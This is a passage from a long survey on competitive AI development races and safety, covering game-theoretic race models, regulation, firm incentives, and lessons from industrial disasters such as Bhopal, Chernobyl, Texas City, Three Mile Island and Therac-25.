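or complete safety if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 1/2 for two teams and 4/5 for five. In a larger field, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own recklessness. Halving the enmity removes the risk altogether for two teams, but leaves it at 3/5 for five.

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, both teams take complete precautions if neither knows any capability. The risk is 1/3 if each team knows only its own capability, and 5/12 if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take fewer precautions to improve its chance of winning, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

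This result depends on the teams choosing once and never responding to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium (an outcome where neither firm gains by changing course alone) is for both to race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is.

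Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. AI companies watch one another's releases and adjust their plans, so this model fits them better than one in which each firm chooses only once. But the firms in the model know how far they are ahead of safety research, whereas real companies can disagree about how far ahead they are and how dangerous that is.

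People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that the comparison may fit when the shared risk is low and fail when it is high.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

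*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, a team plays either SAFE, which costs money, or UNSAFE, which makes the team s times as fast. A team that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability p. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

Suppose the final prize is near and much larger than the income from each round. If every team is careless, they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Carelessness therefore benefits the group when s(1 − p) is greater than 1, or p is below 1 − 1/s. But a careless team that avoids disaster also takes the whole prize from a careful one, so carelessness spreads until p reaches 1 − 1/(3s). For teams that gain 50 per cent in speed, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78:

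- Above 0.78, teams learn to play SAFE without a rule.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, all the teams would do better if everyone played SAFE, but carelessness spreads anyway. A rule that enforces safety helps here.
- Below 0.33, the teams do better on average by taking the risk, so a rule that enforces safety does harm.

The middle zone grows as more teams join. If the prize is far away, income from each round matters more, and careful teams usually prevail. Strict monitoring can then do harm by preventing risk-taking that would have been beneficial.

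Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the competing teams, so "harm" here means losses to those teams. In the main version of the model, a disaster hurts only the team that caused it, and in an extension the teams share the damage. Neither version counts losses to the public. The warning about regulation is therefore reasonable for failures that mostly hurt the developer, such as a product that doesn't work. It gives little reason to oppose rules against accidents like the one in the invented case, where outsiders bear 95 per cent of the harm.

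### What one company can do alone

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026), is that a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

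Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to a slower, safer pace. Gan (2026) is less hopeful. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow only part of the way, so one firm's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every firm.

In Gan's model, three racing companies would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and 4.1 per cent under the rule. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that pace, so the model cannot be evidence that companies are racing this fast.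 It is more useful for comparing remedies. For example, making every company use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the risk only to 53.6 per cent, because the companies would still be racing.

These models offer one explanation for the events of September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow down. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction. A company that would lose by slowing down alone may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone. It may also want a rule that keeps new competitors out, as critics of such proposals warn, and outsiders can't tell these motives apart from a public statement alone.

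### Spending safety gains on speed

Better safety technology may not make a race safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which firms trade safety against performance. In an invented example, a firm accepts a 2 per cent risk of disaster, and a new method then halves the risk at every level of performance. The firm could keep its performance the same and run a 1 per cent risk, but under competition it may build a more capable system until the risk is back to 2 per cent. Economists call this risk compensation, and Rasmussen's drivers do the same when they have better brakes.

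The effect of a safety improvement depends on whether the firm has performance left to gain. A firm that ignores safety has probably already pushed its system as far as it can, so the improvement reduces the risk, but a firm that was holding back for safety can now push its system further. Small improvements may therefore do the least good at the more careful companies, while a large enough improvement helps at all companies. In the model, an improvement can even increase the total risk, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Researchers could test for risk compensation by checking whether an AI company gives its models wider access or more dangerous tasks soon after it introduces a better safeguard.

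### Experiments and evidence from science

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race much like Han's model. Each person acted as a company racing one rival and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. For someone who had played Unsafe in every round, the chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

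Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Participants did not play Unsafe significantly less when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the clearest predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's last move. When a participant had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe next were more than 80 per cent higher if the rival had just played Unsafe.

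The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing the same game adopt more extreme policies than people do, which is a reason not to use them as cheap substitutes for human participants.

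Biology provides stronger evidence that races lower quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit three-dimensional protein structures along with objective measures of how well each structure fits the data. Scientists race to publish the most promising structures first. They finished the most promising structures more than two months faster than the least promising ones, and the quality of the most promising structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

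Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein compared these scientists with government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker in those groups, as we would expect if racing lowers quality. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who believed a project was very competitive planned fewer quality checks. Hill also found that scientists overestimate how much they lose when they are beaten to publication, as he told Kellogg Insight (2025). If the leaders of AI companies make the same mistake about their own race, they may cut corners even when doing so isn't worth it for their own companies.

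### Incentives inside a firm

The managers who decide whether to skip a test can have different stakes from their firm. Suppose a manager can launch on time and get a $50,000 bonus only if she skips a test. Skipping it raises the chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000, and an accident would cost her a job she values at $2 million, so her expected loss is $2,000. Even if the law made the firm pay for all $10 billion of harm from an accident, she would gain by skipping the test unless the firm changed her bonus or gave the decision to someone else.

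A manager who insists on a test is blamed for the delay, but few people will notice if the test prevents an accident. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company. In more than a dozen case studies of firms, Repenning and Sterman found that most organisations reward people who rescue a project at the last minute more than those who prevent the crisis. The rescuers are promoted and then tend to favour people like themselves.

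Shortcuts also look successful at first. If a factory skips maintenance, output rises immediately, and the machines wear out later. Repenning and Sterman describe how this can mislead a manager who demands more work. Suppose each employee finds six extra hours a week, two by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the higher output, concludes that people had been idle, and increases the pressure. Staff then learn to conceal problems. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid known defects and hoped that somebody else would have to admit to a delay first.

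Repenning and Sterman mainly studied productivity and quality, but Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel studied safety directly, using injury records from American companies. They report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that firms that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts had injury rates about 12 per cent higher than other firms. Among the firms that narrowly hit the target, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending or workers had produced more. These are correlations, but they are consistent with managers spending less on training and supervision, or rushing workers, to meet forecasts.

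AI companies may have similar incentives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that their managers probably favour short-term revenue over long-term safety, and that start-ups also feel pressure to survive. A company that will fail without the next launch has little to lose from an accident afterwards. Many employees may also share the reward for a launch, for example through a rise in the company's value. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that shared rewards can lead people to behave dishonestly as a group.

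### Reputation, liability, staff and customers

A firm that cuts corners may lose its good reputation, which in effect raises F. Both Han and colleagues and a follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), allow for this. Customers refuse the product of a team whose carelessness is discovered, so the team earns nothing in that round. When the final prize is near, however, this threat hardly matters, because one round's income is tiny compared with the prize.

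Outside attention seems to improve safety in ordinary business. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at firms with more financial analysts following them, especially where internal governance is weak. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result, since analysts' scrutiny could make firms safer in general while their forecasts tempt managers just short of the target to cut corners.

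Liability raises L. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between profit targets and injuries in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. But a firm can't pay out more than it has, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends compulsory insurance, with insurers requiring minimum precautions. The insurers would still need a credible estimate of q for a kind of accident that has never happened. Liability can also discourage people from looking for problems. *Third-party compliance reviews* notes that a review showing that a company knew about a danger and did not respond may help to prove negligence in court.

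Staff who care about safety can resist a shortcut if they have some power. The link between targets and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, where unions negotiate and enforce safety measures. Private concern is less reliable. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed at the company although he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Staying to reduce the risk can be reasonable, but employees who think a less careful rival would be disastrous may also accept more risk to beat it, as happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model when enmity is high.

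Customers may pay for reliability, and large ones can demand it. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between targets and injuries at firms with many government contracts, which they connect to governments restricting bids from companies with poor safety records. Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of recommendation algorithms and addictive content, which spread widely despite healthy competition between the companies offering them.

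## What inquiries into industrial disasters found

After a disaster, investigators can sometimes establish from records, witnesses and wreckage whether anybody skipped a safeguard. At Bhopal, Chernobyl and Texas City, they found safeguards that existed on paper but did not protect anyone on the day. At Bhopal, managers had switched off some of the safeguards. At Chernobyl, designers had made a safeguard that was itself dangerous, and at Texas City, BP was monitoring the wrong kind of accident.

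### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make pesticides. The liquid heated up, and tens of tonnes of it escaped as gas over the city while people slept. Indian authorities eventually put the deaths at more than 5,000, and other estimates are several times higher.

The plant was designed with several defences. Refrigeration was meant to keep the tank cold enough to slow any reaction, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, and a flare tower to burn any that remained. But managers had shut down the refrigeration months earlier to save money, and the flare tower was out of action because workers had removed a corroded section of its pipe. The scrubber was on standby and was too small for such a release anyway, and the plant's water jets could not spray high enough to reach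 the escaping gas.

The people running the plant knew about the refrigeration and the flare because they had made the decisions about both. The plant was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. In 1982, a team from the American parent company had warned that a serious toxic release was possible. Kroll and colleagues count Bhopal among the disasters whose hazards people knew about well beforehand but did not act on.

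Union Carbide has long maintained that a disgruntled worker put the water in deliberately, while others blame workers who were washing out nearby pipes. The answer matters for deciding who was guilty, but the safeguards were meant to contain a reaction however it started. It is less clear how many people they would have saved had they all been switched on. The refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, but the scrubber would still have been too small.

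### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident began with a safety test. The plant's designers expected that if it lost outside electricity, a turbine would keep powering the cooling pumps for a short time as it spun down. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 although no one had shown that this worked, and tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had not settled the question. Staff tried again on the night of 25 April 1986, and the reactor exploded. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that two workers died that night and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks. It also cites a United Nations committee's figure of some 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Model-based projections of eventual cancer deaths are much higher.

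Four months later, at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting in Vienna, Soviet experts blamed the accident on an improbable series of rule violations by the operators. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) found this explanation plausible and based its first report, INSAG-1, on it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear experts also endorsed the emphasis on human error because it helped them reassure the public that their own reactors were safe.

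The advisory group revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. Several of the supposed violations had not been violations:

- INSAG-1 had stated that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat. No such rule existed, although the advisers thought there should have been one.
- The operators had disconnected the emergency cooling system, but the test plan called for this and the chief engineer had authorised it.
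- They had blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. The plant's normal procedures required this at low power.

Most of the new blame fell on the control rods. These absorb neutrons, so lowering them into a reactor slows the reaction, and in an emergency an operator drops them all at once. At Chernobyl, each rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, there was water beneath the graphite, and the graphite pushed that water out as the rod came down. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds. The rods also took 18 seconds to go in fully. An early design had 68 emergency rods with 7-metre absorbers, the full height of the core, but Unit 4 had 24 with 5-metre absorbers.

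Engineers discovered this in late 1983, more than two years before the accident, when they first started up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the design, but did not. Proposals to limit how far operators could raise the rods were not carried out, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many engineers seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

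The operators did break one important rule by letting the reserve in the core fall below the equivalent of 15 rods. But they thought the limit was there to keep power evenly spread, and did not know that the reserve also affected whether a shutdown would work. The instruments that calculated the reserve were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

The operators also changed the test as they went along. The plan called for 700 megawatts, but power had fallen to 30, and when they could not raise it above about 200, they went ahead at that level. INSAG-7 calls this their most reprehensible action, because the reactor was plainly not in the state the test required. Production pressure had contributed to that state. The grid controller in Kiev had needed electricity, so the reactor ran at half power for some 11 hours before the test, with its emergency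 cooling disconnected throughout.

A Soviet commission, whose 1991 findings form part of the same volume, traced the problem to the plant's approval. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and obtain permission for each. The designers of Unit 4 listed none, although the commission found many. Because the departures were not declared, nobody worked out how to compensate for them or warned the operators. The regulator that approved the safety report in 1975 was then a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The design also had an economic aim, to get more energy out of each load of fuel, and this was one cause of the reactor's instability.

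The Soviet authorities withheld information before and after the Chernobyl accident. A similar reactor near Leningrad had an accident in 1975, which officials attributed to a manufacturing defect. The following year, an expert commission recommended a faster shutdown system, which suggests that it knew the design was at fault. Chernobyl's staff never learned what had happened. After the 1986 accident, Soviet experts identified several of the design defects by early June, and the authorities announced changes to the reactors that month, but the papers they took to Vienna in August left those defects out.

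INSAG-7 is not definitive either. The advisers could not establish for certain what started the power surge, and they still thought some of the operators' decisions were very poor. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, disputed part of INSAG-7's technical account in Nuclear Engineering International. He had a strong personal interest in the matter, but so did the designers whose version INSAG had accepted in 1986.

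### The origin of "safety culture"

INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report, and many people used it before anyone defined it precisely. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" ahead of everything else.

The advisers expected every manager to read this and answer, "But this is what we do already". They therefore added a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves and looked for visible signs of a good culture, such as a safety unit that reports to senior management and enough staff to do the work without rushing.

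The idea of safety culture spread well beyond nuclear power without becoming much more precise. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several competing definitions and notes that none is universal. The term also lends itself to circular reasoning, because an investigator can infer a bad culture from an accident and then cite that culture as the accident's cause. INSAG-7 avoids this when it identifies a specific failing, such as a regulator that did not act independently. It comes closer to circularity when it treats the disconnected emergency cooling as a sign of poor safety culture, even though the advisers believed the disconnection made no difference to the accident.

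INSAG-7 did apply the term more widely, finding the same deficiency in the organisations that designed and regulated the reactors as well as among the operators.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened, as they should have, and sent the liquid to a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, the liquid shot out of the stack, and the vapour ignited. All the dead were in or near trailers for contractors, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the unit to shorten their walk to work. These details come from *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a review by the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion.

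BP had procedures for deciding where trailers could go and for keeping people away during a start-up, but both trailers and people were nearby during this one. Some employees in key jobs had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. The company had cut budgets for training, fire drills and safety meetings without reviewing how the cuts would affect safety.

The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes blunt warnings about the site. A 2002 study warned of a major accident, a 2003 audit judged the condition of the infrastructure "poor", and one of the key risks identified for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". The site had also had earlier incidents with the same venting system, and trouble with the same tower during start-ups.

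BP's leaders tracked safety mainly by counting personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls. Process safety, the prevention of large fires, explosions and toxic releases, has to be measured differently. An independent panel chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, which BP set up at the CSB's urging, concluded in 2007 that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

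A fall in minor injuries can hide a large rise in the risk of a fatal explosion. Suppose a refinery halves its minor injuries from 40 a year to 20, while worn equipment raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If an explosion would kill 15 people, expected deaths from explosions rise tenfold, from 0.015 to 0.15 a year. Yet in 99 years out of 100 there will be no explosion, and managers will see only the fall in injuries.

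The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, had a similar weakness. According to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* (2007), it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and the CSB faulted it for failing to enforce its own process safety rules at refineries. Both checks relied on injury statistics, so they could fail for the same reason.

Industry bodies afterwards wrote standards on trailers, fatigue and measures of process safety. By March 2025, the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations, judging the action on them satisfactory. The exception was a request that OSHA require companies to review how reorganisations, staff changes and budget cuts affect safety. Closing a recommendation records that somebody acted on it, which is easier to measure than whether the action prevented any explosions.

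### A review of 33 studies

Three disasters are too few to show a general pattern. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023), Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues looked for one across high-risk industries. They searched four databases in February 2021 for normalization of deviance and related terms, found 147 papers, and kept 33, of which 14 were about healthcare. One researcher coded the relevant passages and discussed the codes with the others. The team then grouped the codes into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership, badly designed procedures, and the absence of bad consequences.

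The examples suggest that the process is ordinary. Clinicians disconnect monitors before a patient is fully awake, to free the operating room sooner. On some rail journeys, drivers see caution signals the whole way, so they attend to them less. Several papers also reported risk compensation, in which staff took more shortcuts after a new protective measure came in.

Findings also differed by industry. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but people growing used to risk came up in only 3, compared with 8 of the 9 papers on energy and process industries. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that medicine's habit of blaming individuals may keep this hidden. Their idea of production pressure is very broad. It covers both a refinery trying to raise output and a nurse trying to spare a patient discomfort or reach the next one sooner, so finding it in many papers is less informative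 than it sounds.

The evidence is weak, as the reviewers acknowledge. About two-thirds of the papers used existing data, and seven of the rest were case studies. The reviewers did not grade the papers for quality, and they describe their model of how the themes interact as preliminary and untested. The search was also limited because people who use the term "normalization of deviance" in a paper mostly think they have found it. The review shows that researchers in many sectors have found the concept useful for describing what they saw. Barkett and colleagues go further than the review supports when they cite it as consistent evidence that the same dynamics appear in every sector examined.

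### What inquiries cannot show

An invented example puts numbers on Sidney Dekker's warning that nobody investigates the deviations that end safely. Suppose there are 1,000 plants, ten of them explode, and investigators find an ignored warning at nine of the ten. That looks damning, but its meaning depends on the plants nobody investigated:

| | Plants that ignored a warning | Plants that did not | Risk if ignored | Risk if not |
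|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring warnings is common | 900, of which 9 explode | 100, of which 1 explodes | 1% | 1% |
| Ignoring warnings is less common | 300, of which 9 explode | 700, of which 1 explodes | 3% | 0.14% |

Ignoring a warning makes no difference to the risk in the first case and makes an explosion 21 times as likely in the second, but the ten inquiries would read the same in both.

The Soviet commission's report on Chernobyl includes a comparison that inquiries usually lack. Psychologists had compared the plant's staff with those at other nuclear plants and found them no better and no worse. That counts against the idea that unusually careless people caused the accident, and makes it more likely that another crew could have done the same.

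Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important warning stand out from the many that came to nothing. The risk register entry "Texas City kills someone" is chilling in hindsight, but to judge the managers who read it at the time, one would need to know how many other refineries had similar entries.

Findings about physical causes still hold. Engineers can calculate how the graphite affected the Chernobyl reactor as the control rods went in, and people would have survived at Texas City if the trailers had been further away. Inquiries are also good evidence that a particular safeguard was off or that a particular person had received a warning. They are much weaker evidence of how far production pressure or culture raises the risk of disaster, because measuring that requires a comparison with organisations that had no disaster.

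### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

AI models are harder to predict than reactors, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Engineers can write down the physical laws that a reactor obeys, whereas nobody has a theory that reliably predicts what a new AI model will do. Barkett and colleagues accept that AI failures are harder to measure than erosion on an O-ring, and that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal for the system. However, Chernobyl's designers had no calculations of the reactor's instability below half power, and adequate computer models became available only shortly before the accident. AI developers also have one advantage over reactor engineers, because they can run the same model thousands of times in a test, while nobody can repeat a reactor explosion that way.

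Refineries and reactors also have decades of operating data. AI companies collect enormous amounts of data on how people use their models, but a more capable model may behave differently from the one that produced the data. Drift in AI safety standards is also harder to tell from sensible revision than it was at NASA, because the standards are only a few years old.

A nuclear plant needs a licence, but a company in the United States can release a frontier AI model without one, and it largely writes and applies its own safety policy. Chernobyl showed that official approval offers little protection if the regulator belongs to the organisation it regulates or never receives a list of the defects. The case for outside approval of AI models therefore depends on the regulator's independence and access to information.

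Independent investigation is the weakest point for AI. The CSB could examine BP's records and publish findings that embarrassed both the company and a fellow federal agency. Outsiders studying an AI incident usually begin with the company's own account, much as INSAG began with the Soviet account of Chernobyl in 1986. Correcting that account took six years and new documents. Barkett and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents independently of the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full.

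In favour of the comparison, Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that safety science has to start again, because people still have to set requirements, approve releases and pass on bad news. Much of what went wrong in these disasters had little to do with chemistry or nuclear physics. For example, people turned off safeguards to save money, or promised repairs and never made them. AI companies often run capability evaluations with some safeguards off, much as the Chernobyl crew ran a safety test with a protective system disconnected. The crew carried on after the conditions had changed. INSAG advised stopping such a test when it departs from the plan and assessing any change by a procedure agreed beforehand, a rule an AI company could adopt whether or not its models resemble reactors.

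The comparison with industrial disasters does not show how likely an AI disaster is. Its supporters can also make it too hard to refute. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI is harder to inspect than older technologies, and that this difference "heightens the concern". That may well be true, but if similarities and differences both count as signs of danger, the history of other industries adds little to the argument. Better evidence would come from independent audits like those Brundage and colleagues propose, provided that the audits included companies with no known incident and recorded which safeguards were running on an ordinary day.

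## Human error in accidents with complex automation

In many hazardous systems, the last safeguard is a person who watches a machine and takes over if it fails. When that person does not act in time, investigators often give the cause as "human error". In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers make such errors likely by how they divide the work between the operator and the machine.

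### The ironies of automation

A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever proved too hard to automate. These tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and the operator gets little practice at them. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings an industrial process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. An experienced operator who has spent a year only watching the automatic controls may again control the process like a beginner. That operator has to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

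An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to step in suddenly can't do that.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used to detect the event, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An employee supervising an AI agent that works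 faster than anyone can read has the same problem.

Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wants training to teach general strategies as well. If a failure develops within seconds, she thinks the response has to be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the plant shouldn't be built.

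Automation can still reduce accidents even if it makes operators worse at catching faults. Suppose a hypothetical plant run by hand has 100 dangerous faults a year and its operators catch 90, which leaves 10 accidents. Automation then deals with all but 5 of the faults, but the operators are out of practice and catch only half of those, so accidents fall to 2.5 a year. However, a designer who assumed that operators would still catch 90 per cent would have predicted 0.5 a year, a fifth of the actual number.

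Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, with a few small studies, so accident investigations are a useful check on it.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. The valve should then have closed but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. About half the core melted, although little radiation reached the public.

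The designers expected the operators to recognise a leak and keep the emergency cooling pumps running. But the light for the relief valve went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, whether or not the valve had moved, so the operators believed it was shut. They also relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. The level was high because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the tank. Their training had taught them never to let the tank fill completely and had not prepared them for a leak at the top of it. Within minutes, they cut back the emergency cooling.

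Other signs also pointed to a leak, such as a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the staff were used to high readings. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Barkett and colleagues interpret this as normalization of deviance, because the staff could not treat every anomaly as a crisis and had learned to work around anomalies. Perrow treated Three Mile Island as a leading example of a normal accident.

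The crew had much longer to think than the people in the later cases, but their wrong diagnosis lasted until a newly arrived supervisor had them close a backup valve.

On 24 September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a fault that began in almost the same way, and its relief valve also stuck open. Its operators also cut back the emergency cooling, and they needed about 20 minutes to find the leak. The plant was running at low power, and the core was undamaged. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He is hardly neutral, but when two crews make the same mistake, their training is a more likely cause than individual carelessness. After Davis-Besse, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer asked for clearer instructions, but they had not reached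 Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. It criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for being so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put safety first. The regulator could label a problem that affected several plants "generic" and then finish licensing an individual plant without solving the problem.

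### Therac-25

The operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer, had even less information to work with. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there is no official report because nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits and regulators' files.

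The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays took an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which was safe only if a turntable had moved the right equipment into its path. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against a wrong setting. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these off the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The two machines allow a nearly controlled comparison, which is rare in accident research, because related software faults were later found in the Therac-20. They had injured nobody there because the interlocks were still in place.

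AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

Operators worked at a console outside the treatment room and had to decide whether to continue when the machine stopped, which it did often. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The screen might show only the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. After many of these faults, the operator could resume treatment up to five times by pressing a single key. One operator testified that instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

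On 26 July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator tried again, as was standard practice, and kept getting the same result until the machine suspended treatment. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. Closer attention by the operator would not have helped, because the display wrongly showed that no radiation had been delivered.

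AECL was better placed to see the pattern. After the first overdose, which happened in Marietta, Georgia, a hospital physicist had asked the company in June 1985 whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the Hamilton overdose, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch assembly and software anyway and told hospitals that this had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000).

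In February 1986, AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had investigated an incident in Hamilton seven months earlier. It gave a similar answer after an overdose in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March. The Tyler hospital put the machine back into service, and on 11 April it overdosed another patient.

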